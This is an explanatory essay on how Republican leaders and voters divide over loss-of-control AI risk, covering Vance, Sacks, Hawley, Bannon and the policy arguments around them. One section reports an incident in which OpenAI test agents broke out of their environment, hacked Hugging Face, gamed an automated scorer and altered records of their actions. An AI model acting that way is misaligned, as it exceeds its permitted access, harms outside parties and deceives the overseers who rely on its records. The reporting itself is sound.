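# The Republican split over catastrophic AI risk

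## What is loss-of-control risk, and who speaks for Republicans on it?

Republicans disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, if so, what the government should do. President Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks have dismissed the danger or played it down. Senator Josh Hawley, the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Steve Bannon regard AI as a threat and oppose the administration's hands-off policy. Many Republican voters also worry about AI, though often for reasons other than losing control of it.

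Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. One route is misuse, such as using an AI system to build a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Discussions of both dangers mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Discussions of loss of control often also cover superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

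### What loss of control means

Definitions vary, but the careful ones are strict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. AI products already do things their makers never intended, but that alone doesn't meet the second, more demanding condition. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. That was alarming, but the company could still change the product or switch it off.

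According to the same report, a real loss of control would require a system that can undermine human oversight by hiding what it does from monitors, carrying out long plans and defeating attempts to shut it down. The system would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to the internet or a power grid.

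An AI system could tend to resist human control without having a will of its own. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and a system can learn something other than what the developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what people intended. A far more capable misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal.

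Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Republicans on either side of the question can therefore cite some experts who agree with them.

Loss of control could also happen slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, uses the term both for AI systems actively defeating human controls and for people passively ceding control to them. Some conservative writing comes close to describing the passive kind. An essay in The American Conservative lists machines gradually replacing human judgment among the fears of AI's critics on the right. But when Republicans argue about AI "going rogue", they mean the active kind, and since July 2026 they have had an actual event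 to argue about.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) in a closed test environment with limited internet access. Without any human telling them to, they got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

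OpenAI was slow to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to the chronology in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own models until July 20, and it said so publicly a day later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several earlier occasions on which the models exploited security flaws and left their test environments.

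Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised, unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving its problems in the intended way. They spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate to the automated scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also altered records of their own actions.

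The incident was not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because OpenAI regained control of its models and has since tightened both their isolation and its monitoring. The models were also running without the full safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. An optimist can fairly call the episode a containment failure with an engineering fix. Still, the report, published in February, had described abilities of this sort as rudimentary, confined to laboratory settings and usually easy to detect. Five months later, hundreds of agents were inside another company's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The same article mentions alarm among members of Congress and similar escapes that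 Anthropic and Meta had reported within the previous month.

### Four worries that are about something else

Most Republican complaints about AI concern things other than loss of control. As a rough test, a complaint is about something else if it would still apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Fear for jobs would remain even if people could reliably control AI, since AI they control can replace a worker at least as well as AI they don't. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026), Nicastro puts the displacement of American workers first among the worries of the right's AI skeptics, whom he finds mostly on the religious and populist right. Economists disagree about how large the displacement will be.

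Harm to children is a little harder to separate from loss-of-control risk. A chatbot that draws a teenager into an unhealthy attachment may be behaving in a way its developer never intended, which is misalignment on a small scale. But the developer can still withdraw the product. The usual remedy is to limit minors' access to chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory.

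People who worry about AI censorship and surveillance fear that a government or a company will have too much control over AI, and through it over citizens. This fear and the fear of losing control of AI can call for opposite policies. A federal agency with the power to inspect and block AI models would reassure someone who worries about loss of control, but might horrify someone who expects that agency to police opinions.

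People also object to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, mostly because of their local effects on land, water, noise and electricity bills. Polls show that even a majority of Republicans oppose data center construction in their own communities (Merica and Choi, 2026, *The unique Republican divide on data centers*). Blocking enough data centers would slow AI development, so people who want to slow AI for other reasons can end up opposing the same projects as people with local complaints.

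Politicians and activists have no particular reason to keep these issues separate, and some have good reason to combine them. On September 9, 2026, Joe Allen, an ally of Bannon's, debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, before a right-wing audience in Dallas. Allen called data centers an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants". He said these had "already broken out and invaded other companies", according to Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, which seems to refer to the July incident. He also told the audience that AI companies were using data centers to train replacements for American workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Far Right Pivots to Hating Algorithmic Immigrants*. His remarks covered immigration, jobs, data centers and loss of control, and people who clapped could have been applauding any of these. A poll that asks Republicans only whether AI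 "concerns" them is ambiguous in the same way.

### The administration, the dissenters and the voters

Trump was president from January 2017 to January 2021 and has been president again since January 20, 2025. In September 2026, after a round of public warnings about AI, he called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax and ruled out any slowdown, as CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports. Vance represented Ohio in the Senate from January 2023 until January 2025, when he became vice president.

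Sacks, a venture capitalist, has a more complicated status. Trump named him White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency on December 5, 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). On March 26, 2026, Sacks announced that he was stepping down, having used up his time as a special government employee, a temporary position. Reuters reported that he moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a purely advisory body, as co-chair. Yet in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He said in the interview that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". Sacks and investors such as Lonsdale belong to the accelerationists, the Republicans and their business allies who want AI built faster and with few new rules.

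The populist dissenters on the other side, Hawley, Greene and Bannon, distrust the AI companies. Hawley, the only one of the three who can vote on a bill, has been a senator from Missouri since January 2019. According to Nicastro, he has recently made opposition to AI increasingly central to his political brand. Greene represented a Georgia district in the House from January 2021 until she resigned on January 5, 2026, after a public break with Trump. Bannon ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign and was White House chief strategist from January to August 2017. He has held no office since, but his *War Room* program reaches a large audience of Trump supporters.

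Nicastro also counts two Republican governors among the skeptics, both of them more conventional figures: Ron DeSantis, in office in Florida since 2019, and Spencer Cox, in office in Utah since 2021. After Trump's "hoax" remark, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But "seriously" is vague, and the lawmakers may not all have had the same risks in mind.

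The third group is the base, meaning Republican voters, among whom self-described MAGA supporters are the most attached to Trump. Critics and admirers of both sides often describe the split as elite against base. In September 2025, WORLD's opinion piece *The right's looming war over AI* described a "tech right" at odds with the party's social conservatives. One participant in the fight told The Daily Signal, for *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that the parts of Trump's coalition that don't side with the accelerationists make up "80% plus" of the base.

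That figure may be unreliable because it comes from adding up factions (pro-family conservatives, populists, China hawks) and assuming that the members of each agree with its activists about AI. A churchgoing voter may have no view on the subject. The dissenters are also elites. Hawley went to Stanford and Yale Law School, where Vance also studied, and Bannon worked at Goldman Sachs. So far, the visible dispute is between two groups of prominent Republicans, each claiming to have voters' support.

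"Elite against base" is therefore a hypothesis, and a fairly demanding one. Ordinary Republicans would have to share the dissenters' fear of catastrophe, not only dislike data centers. They would also have to keep that fear after hearing it was a hoax from Trump, whose word is the party's strongest leader cue (a signal that voters use to decide what to think). To change what politicians do, the issue would also need salience, meaning that it matters to voters when they choose a candidate.

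### What counts as the party's position

American parties have no central body that can set a position for every officeholder. Working out where Republicans stand on AI therefore means drawing on several sources, which can conflict.

Trump's position carries the most weight while Republicans hold the White House, but his statements and his orders are different kinds of evidence. In June 2026, three months before he called fears of superintelligence a hoax, he ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. OpenAI then delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, as Fatimah recounts. The order addressed national security, so it doesn't strictly contradict his later dismissal. Still, the government intervened in the industry by holding back a commercial product, despite what Trump posts online.

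Votes in Congress are better evidence than speeches because they put every member on record and can bind a future president. Sponsoring a bill is weaker evidence than a vote. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act that addresses loss of control, but until the Senate votes on it, Hawley is the only Republican whose position it shows. Republican legislatures and governors can also write state AI laws that the White House dislikes. Congress can stop them through preemption, a federal law that overrides state law. One form of preemption is a moratorium, which bars states from regulating AI for a set number of years. A Republican's vote on preemption is therefore also a vote on whether Republican-led states may set AI policies that differ from the White House's.

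The 2024 Republican platform, the program that the party adopted at its presidential convention, promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and praised AI development in general terms, but it did not mention loss of control. Republicans held an extra convention in Dallas in September 2026, which the party chairman had promoted as "a Trump-a-Palooza". OPB's *Republicans slam Democrats and declare devotion to Trump during unusual midterm convention* (2026) portrays an event devoted to Trump himself, with no presidential candidate to nominate.

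The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so Republicans will choose a new nominee in 2028. A nominee can overturn a party position that looked permanent. For decades Republican leaders mostly favored free trade, but in 2016 the party's voters picked a candidate who promised tariffs, and most of those leaders came to support his position.

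## Why do Vance and Sacks reject warnings of AI catastrophe?

Three weeks after taking office, Vance presented the new administration's view of AI safety to a summit of governments and technology companies in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that countries would win it by building things, from power plants to chip factories. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which was the theme of the first summit in the series in 2023.

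Instead of safety, Vance offered four commitments. American AI would stay the world's "gold standard" and other countries' first choice. The administration would regulate lightly, because heavy rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would be free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a censorship tool. AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Free-market groups loved the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its vision of "permissionless innovation", which lets people build a new technology without first asking the government.

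Vance gave no reason to think that loss of control is unlikely. The dangers he described all came from people: authoritarian governments that steal AI for surveillance and propaganda, and big companies that use it to control what users think. He ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. A sword does nothing unless someone uses it, so the comparison leaves out the case in which the AI system itself is the danger.

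Vance added that his approach didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters". His argument in Paris was therefore about priorities. He thought governments were focusing too much on what could go wrong, and that excessive caution would do more harm than the risks it prevented.

### Vance's record after Paris

A month later, Vance denied that AI was dividing the party. He told a technology conference in Washington that worries about tension between techno-optimists and the populist right rested on a faulty premise, and called himself "a proud member of both tribes", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

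Vance spoke most directly about loss of control in May 2025, when Ross Douthat, a conservative New York Times columnist, interviewed him in Rome. Vance had been reading *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Rodriguez and Cox summarize its ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

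People who fear loss of control could take that answer as a defeat, because Vance turned at once to China, or as progress, because a sitting vice president had treated a pause as an open question. In *AI #117*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called Vance's remarks "remarkably good thoughts" and credited him with actually thinking about the subject. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* was harsher. It accused him of mistakes more typical of people in technology, who in its view often understand neither economics nor public policy. Vance was moderately optimistic about jobs, and told Douthat that technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers". City Journal quoted that passage with approval.

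In the same interview, Vance said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, but that the Catholic Church was (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Vance, a Catholic convert, has returned to this idea repeatedly. When Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) in May 2026 that urged restraint in AI development, Vance said that what he had read of it "sounds very profound" (Political Wire, 2026). He told NBC that AI raised deep questions about work, war and how people treat one another, and that the Church was best placed to lead on them. Gizmodo read these remarks as a possible sign of distance from Trump's circle.

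Two days after praising the encyclical, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. By September he was describing AI in spiritual terms. On a Christian podcast, he said he sensed a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, and he cited a burial ceremony that people had held for a retired AI model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* that he also found asking a chatbot for marital advice "kind of satanic".

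Most of these remarks concern what people do with AI that works as designed: they confide in it, mourn it, or let it choose whom to kill. Such remarks are easy to mistake for worry about catastrophe. The Air Force speech comes closest to addressing loss of control, since a rule that humans must authorize lethal force would preserve some human control over weapons. But the speech was advice to officers and put no limit on what AI companies may build. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy.

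In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory endorsed the call. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Vance told reporters on September 14 that he didn't think Americans "should be scared of anything" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but he found it odd that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them". In the clip that Rupar (2026) posted, Vance compared their request to a Trojan horse.

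Vance went further on *All-In*, a podcast about business and technology that Sacks co-hosts. He asked why people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had "built Frankenstein" and then proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as quoted in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He added that if it was too late to stop, they should build defenses. He complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a powerful hacking tool, while companies desperate to defend themselves against it couldn't get the means to do so.

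Taken literally, "stop" asks more of the companies than Amodei had asked of anyone. But Vance said they should stop if they are building a monster, and he never said whether he thinks they are. His alternative, giving companies better defensive software, helps more against human hackers who use AI than against a system that its own developer can no longer correct, particularly if that system is more capable than the defensive software.

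In the same interview, Vance hurt his own side's case by saying that everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and that "it's not about regulatory capture". A day or two earlier, he had been talking about Trojan horses. By early October, he was again treating the alarm as the problem. *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that he likened the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to the pandemic.

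Over twenty months, Vance's tone changed much more than his policy. He conceded that safety concerns are legitimate, that he did not know whether America could pause, that machines should not make lethal decisions and that the most prominent person warning about AI is sincere, but not that loss of control is likely or that the government should limit how powerful a system a company may build. In September he demanded only that companies act voluntarily. He expressed his suspicion of large firms that ask for safety rules in nearly the same words he had used at the Paris summit. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls the stance a "half-skeptical act" aimed at the next presidential race. Vance could also be sincerely uneasy about AI and still think regulation is the wrong remedy.

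### Would China win if America slowed down?

Vance has mostly questioned the people who warn of AI catastrophe and the remedies they propose. Sacks also makes several independent arguments that the warnings themselves are wrong.

The argument Republicans repeat most is that the United States and China are competing to lead in AI, that the leader will gain a lasting economic and military advantage, and that China would not match American restraint. On this view, slowing down would hand the advantage to an authoritarian government. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." On an August 2026 episode of *All-In*, Sacks and his co-hosts warned that heavy regulation would cede technological leadership to China, according to a summary by Shortform (2026).

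In Paris, Vance said that countries that bought cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian states had let those states into their information networks, and that AI would repeat the pattern. The fear extends beyond Republicans. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese dominance of the "global AI stack", from chips to applications, is a major concern.

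The most basic objection to the China argument is that if neither country can control superintelligence, it hardly matters which builds it first. Vance's image of Americans enslaved to Chinese AI assumes that China would remain in charge of its own systems. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks loss of control is likely, but someone who thinks it remote, and Chinese dominance quite probable, can reasonably keep Sacks's order of priorities. The China argument therefore depends on the risk of losing control being small and can't be used to show that it is.

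Kokotajlo and his colleagues dispute the premise that China would never agree to restraint. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, their sequel to *AI 2027*, the United States and China strike a verified deal that bans runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. The mechanism, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, is radical openness about AI research on both sides, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding. Sacks's side can reasonably reply that nobody has tested such a deal, that each government would have to let its main rival see its most valuable research, and that a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead.

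It's also unclear how much of a race there is. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (Douthat, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the United States and China have such different goals for AI that the word "race" hardly fits. Speed also does little to protect a lead that a rival can steal. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major laboratories assume Chinese intelligence has already penetrated them. He said the protective measures that might work would slow the laboratories down against their competitors. Sacks has defended selling some advanced American chips to China, on the theory that Chinese firms would then depend on American hardware. That position is in tension with the claim that America can't spare a few months, though it may be shrewd trade policy.

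The China argument is strong against a long halt by America alone, but much weaker against a rule that companies must test a model for several weeks before release, unless China is only weeks behind.

### Have the predictions of a takeoff failed?

In August 2025 Sacks posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that people who warned of catastrophe had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, leave every competitor behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models were getting similar scores, and the companies kept overtaking one another.

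His description of the market has held up well, as no company has taken a decisive lead. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower race in September 2026. They would have had little reason to do so if one of them had already won.

But the post was premature as a verdict on the forecasts. *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario, puts the takeoff in 2027, and Sacks declared it wrong more than a year before it could have come true. He could have made a better point by citing the forecasters' own revisions. In a May 2025 interview, Kokotajlo already gave a best guess nearer to 2028 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). A forecast whose date keeps getting later deserves less trust. But a delay of a year or so gives little comfort if the event is human extinction, and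 Kokotajlo's team still expects superintelligence within a few years unless governments intervene.

AI capabilities in 2026 also count against the more relaxed reading of Sacks's post, that progress was leveling off. Agents now do much of the programming at leading AI companies, and most takeoff forecasts begin with automated programming. Vance himself described Anthropic's latest models as a hacking tool that frightened other businesses. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. None of this is the runaway self-improvement that the scenario describes, but it is roughly the kind of ability one would expect to see first.

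Another problem with the argument is that loss of control doesn't require one company to pull far ahead of the rest. The July incident happened in a market as crowded as Sacks had said. A tight race may even raise the risk, because a company with rivals a few weeks behind has a strong reason to shorten its testing.

### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Sacks is best known for the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation for their own benefit, often against smaller rivals. In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups. He repeated the accusation in August 2026 and added examples. According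 to Shortform, these included unsupported predictions of job losses and contrived studies of "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) that Anthropic had promoted on *60 Minutes*.

Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs lawyers, audits and paperwork whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand, and an expense that a large company barely notices may make a startup give up. In Paris, Vance gave the example of Europe's privacy law, saying that small firms faced endless legal costs or huge fines and that some had blocked European users.

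A warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits, as when a company that sells smoke detectors warns about fires. The accusation that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture is a reason to check the company's claims about AI, but it doesn't show that they are false.

The charge that people warn about AI to profit from regulation also fits some of them poorly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused AI companies, including Anthropic, of gambling with ordinary people's lives. Resigning made him less likely to profit from rules that shield the company from competitors. Kokotajlo left OpenAI too. Vance said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei was not being cynical.

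Sacks's better argument could be right even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere. Economists talk of "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers did so because the bans were good for business. Both motives can be present in an AI company, sometimes in the same person. A founder who sincerely fears the technology may still prefer safety rules that his company already follows.

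Whether a safety rule protects incumbents depends on what it requires and of whom. A license that every developer must obtain before releasing a model would protect them almost as much as Sacks says. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startups Sacks says he is defending are exempt from those duties. Anthropic's support for that law is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller competitors.

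### Is a powerful regulator the greater danger?

Sacks also thinks that attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the risk itself. In the August podcast he attacked a proposal for a new self-regulatory body for the industry. He argued that, whatever its backers called it, the body would work like a government agency whose approval companies needed before releasing a model. He preferred to leave safety to open methods such as published papers, conferences and technical standards, and to existing liability law, under which people can sue a company that harms them.

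Fear of censorship underlies Vance and Sacks's position. Sacks has said that the AI future he worries about looks more like *1984* than *The Terminator*. Republicans who remember fights over social media moderation find this plausible. Vance also linked AI to censorship in Paris, where he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, then promised that American AI would never restrict free speech.

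His preferred methods have limits, however. Companies can ignore standards, and conferences can't make anyone delay a product. Liability is more promising, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But courts act only after the harm, and the damages from an AI catastrophe would exceed everything the company owned, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

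Some people who fear AI much more than Sacks does also prefer liability, but want it to be harsher. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz proposed that when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, its developer should be strictly liable, perhaps even criminally. Strict liability means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. This would deter companies without creating a powerful agency. It wouldn't solve the problem of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, though the threat of prison might deter a chief executive when the threat of bankruptcy wouldn't.

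The administration's conduct weakens Sacks's objection further. Officials got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and in September Trump boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things, naming Amodei, and promised to continue. So the government already exercises power over frontier AI, largely at the president's discretion. Anyone who fears political control of AI should worry about that arrangement at least as much as about an agency with published rules, deadlines and a right of appeal. Sacks's objection is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers, but a much weaker reason to have no regulator.

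### Why don't frightened companies slow themselves down?

When the companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Basu reports, Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, took up the argument the same week. It is Sacks's most effective argument in a debate because it makes the companies look either insincere or weak.

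The reply is that AI companies face a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group has reason to do something that leaves the whole group worse off. Suppose two companies can each either race or slow down. Each would most like to race while the other slows down, since it would then take the other's customers, investors and staff. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and they end up with an outcome they like less than slowing down together.

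Sacks could object that this ranking only makes sense for a company that doesn't believe its own warnings, because nobody who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone should want to build it first. The objection is fair and changes the problem. A company that believed its warnings would most want every company to slow down. But if it slowed down by itself, it still wouldn't be safe, because its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care. It would need to know that they had slowed down too. Kokotajlo's report about security suggests that companies already face the same pressure. They reportedly skip protections they know they need because adding them would take time.

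AI companies don't simply agree with one another to slow down, partly because the law may forbid it. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Mowshowitz calls an antitrust waiver the easiest first step. It would let the companies talk, test each other's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers blocking them. It would also help show whether they would slow down if they could do so together. They could no longer blame competition among themselves, though they could still point to any company that refused to join, and to China.

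Sacks's argument about China conflicts with his advice to AI companies. He says that America can't slow down because China would race ahead, which is a collective-action problem between countries. When companies make the same argument about their rivals, he tells them to slow down first. He could say that the cases differ, since the heads of several American companies have publicly endorsed a slowdown and China's leaders have made no such offer. That difference would justify expecting more cooperation among companies than among governments, but not expecting any one company to stop on its own.

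Vance told companies to stop if they were building something monstrous, but he also criticized Anthropic on *All-In* because other businesses couldn't get the tools they wanted. Companies that hold back a dangerous capability can expect similar complaints from customers who need it for defense.

### Sacks's investments

Critics have questioned Sacks's own motives. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and as a special government employee he could keep working in the private sector while advising the president. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he held 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. Less than two weeks later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, a cause Sacks had championed.

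Sacks called the newspaper's story a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and had no conflict of interest. The White House had granted him ethics waivers for his work on cryptocurrency and AI, reasoning that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings and that the rest was too small a part of his wealth to influence him.

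That defense may be accurate, and Sacks favored light regulation of technology long before he joined the government. But he asks the public to discount Amodei's warnings because Anthropic would profit from the rules they might produce. By the same standard, the public should discount reassurance from an investor whose portfolio would profit from the absence of those rules, though neither man's finances affect whether an AI system could escape human control.

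## Why do Hawley, Greene and Bannon treat AI as a danger?

Hawley, Greene and Bannon distrust most of the AI industry, mainly for reasons that would hold even if no AI system ever disobeyed its owner. Hawley and Bannon think AI gives too much power to a few rich men and will take ordinary people's jobs. Greene's main complaint was that the federal government should not stop states from regulating it. Hawley also has a religious objection. They talk less often about humans losing control of AI, and when Hawley or Bannon does, he is usually repeating or endorsing someone else's warning.

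### Power in a few hands

Hawley made the fullest case that AI is a danger on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right in Washington. Discussion of technology at earlier conferences had mainly been about censorship, economic concentration and culture. In 2025 it centered on AI, and several speakers criticized what The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) calls the "techno right".

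In his speech, Hawley attacked transhumanism, the project of surpassing human nature through technology. He traced it to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley stressed the phrase "a few of us", which to him showed that transhumanism had always been a plan for an elite, who look down on people who work with their bodies and want to rule in their place.

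He then connected this to smartphones and social media, which he said had moved power "from us to them" by harvesting personal data and deciding who could speak. AI, he said, would make that transfer permanent. *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, highlights his conclusion that "artificial intelligence threatens the common man's liberty". The worst future he described was a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans would rule everyone else with AI's help.

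In that future, AI does exactly what its owners want. If people lost control of AI, the technology barons would lose their power along with everyone else, so Hawley's main fear in the speech is nearly the opposite of loss of control. He said the government should inspect all frontier AI systems, but his stated purpose was to learn "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy", which concerns the companies' intentions rather than how the systems might behave.

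That evening Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sat next to Trump at a White House dinner for technology executives. WORLD compared the two scenes and noted that the right had until recently treated Zuckerberg as a pariah. Three months later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump answered his texts at any hour. Someone who already believes that a few rich men are taking over the country could easily see this as more evidence.

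Bannon's distrust is more personal. On *War Room* in November 2025, he targeted AI executives rather than the technology, mocking them as "boy geniuses" who had never accomplished anything. He called them "out of control" and, outside a narrow area of technology, "completely and totally incompetent", according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025). He also complained that the country had bet its economy on them.

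### Work reserved for humans

At the conference Hawley predicted that self-driving vehicles would put America's 3.5 million truckers, along with taxi and delivery drivers, out of work "near instantly". He said job losses in factories, banks and fast-food restaurants would follow. He gave no evidence for the speed, and trucking companies can't replace whole fleets overnight even when the technology is ready.

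On office work, Hawley cited an unnamed chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made that forecast in May 2025. Sacks cites predictions like this as proof that Anthropic is trying to scare people, but Hawley treats this one as an admission, saying, "That's what the tech titans openly tell us."

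Hawley's remedy is to reserve most jobs for people by law, which goes much further than retraining programs or unemployment benefits. Only humans could legally drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents, and companies would have to report every time they replaced a worker with a machine. Taken literally, the driving rule would ban the driverless taxis that already carry passengers in several American cities.

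Hawley defended the idea by arguing that a man without work can't support a family and isn't free. The rule is meant to protect truckers and paralegals, but it would also slow the passive kind of loss of control, an effect Hawley didn't mention. An AI system barred from signing contracts or legally acting on anyone's behalf has fewer ways to accumulate money and authority.

Bannon presents AI's threat to jobs as a political threat to Trump. In December 2025 he warned that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI was a trap that could unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). He feared that AI would destroy the livelihoods of the working-class voters who had elected Trump. The White House answered, as Vance had in Paris, that AI will help workers and not replace them. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*,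 Bannon also dismissed the feuds then dividing right-wing media personalities as "all noise". He was preparing for a fight over AI in the 2026 midterms.

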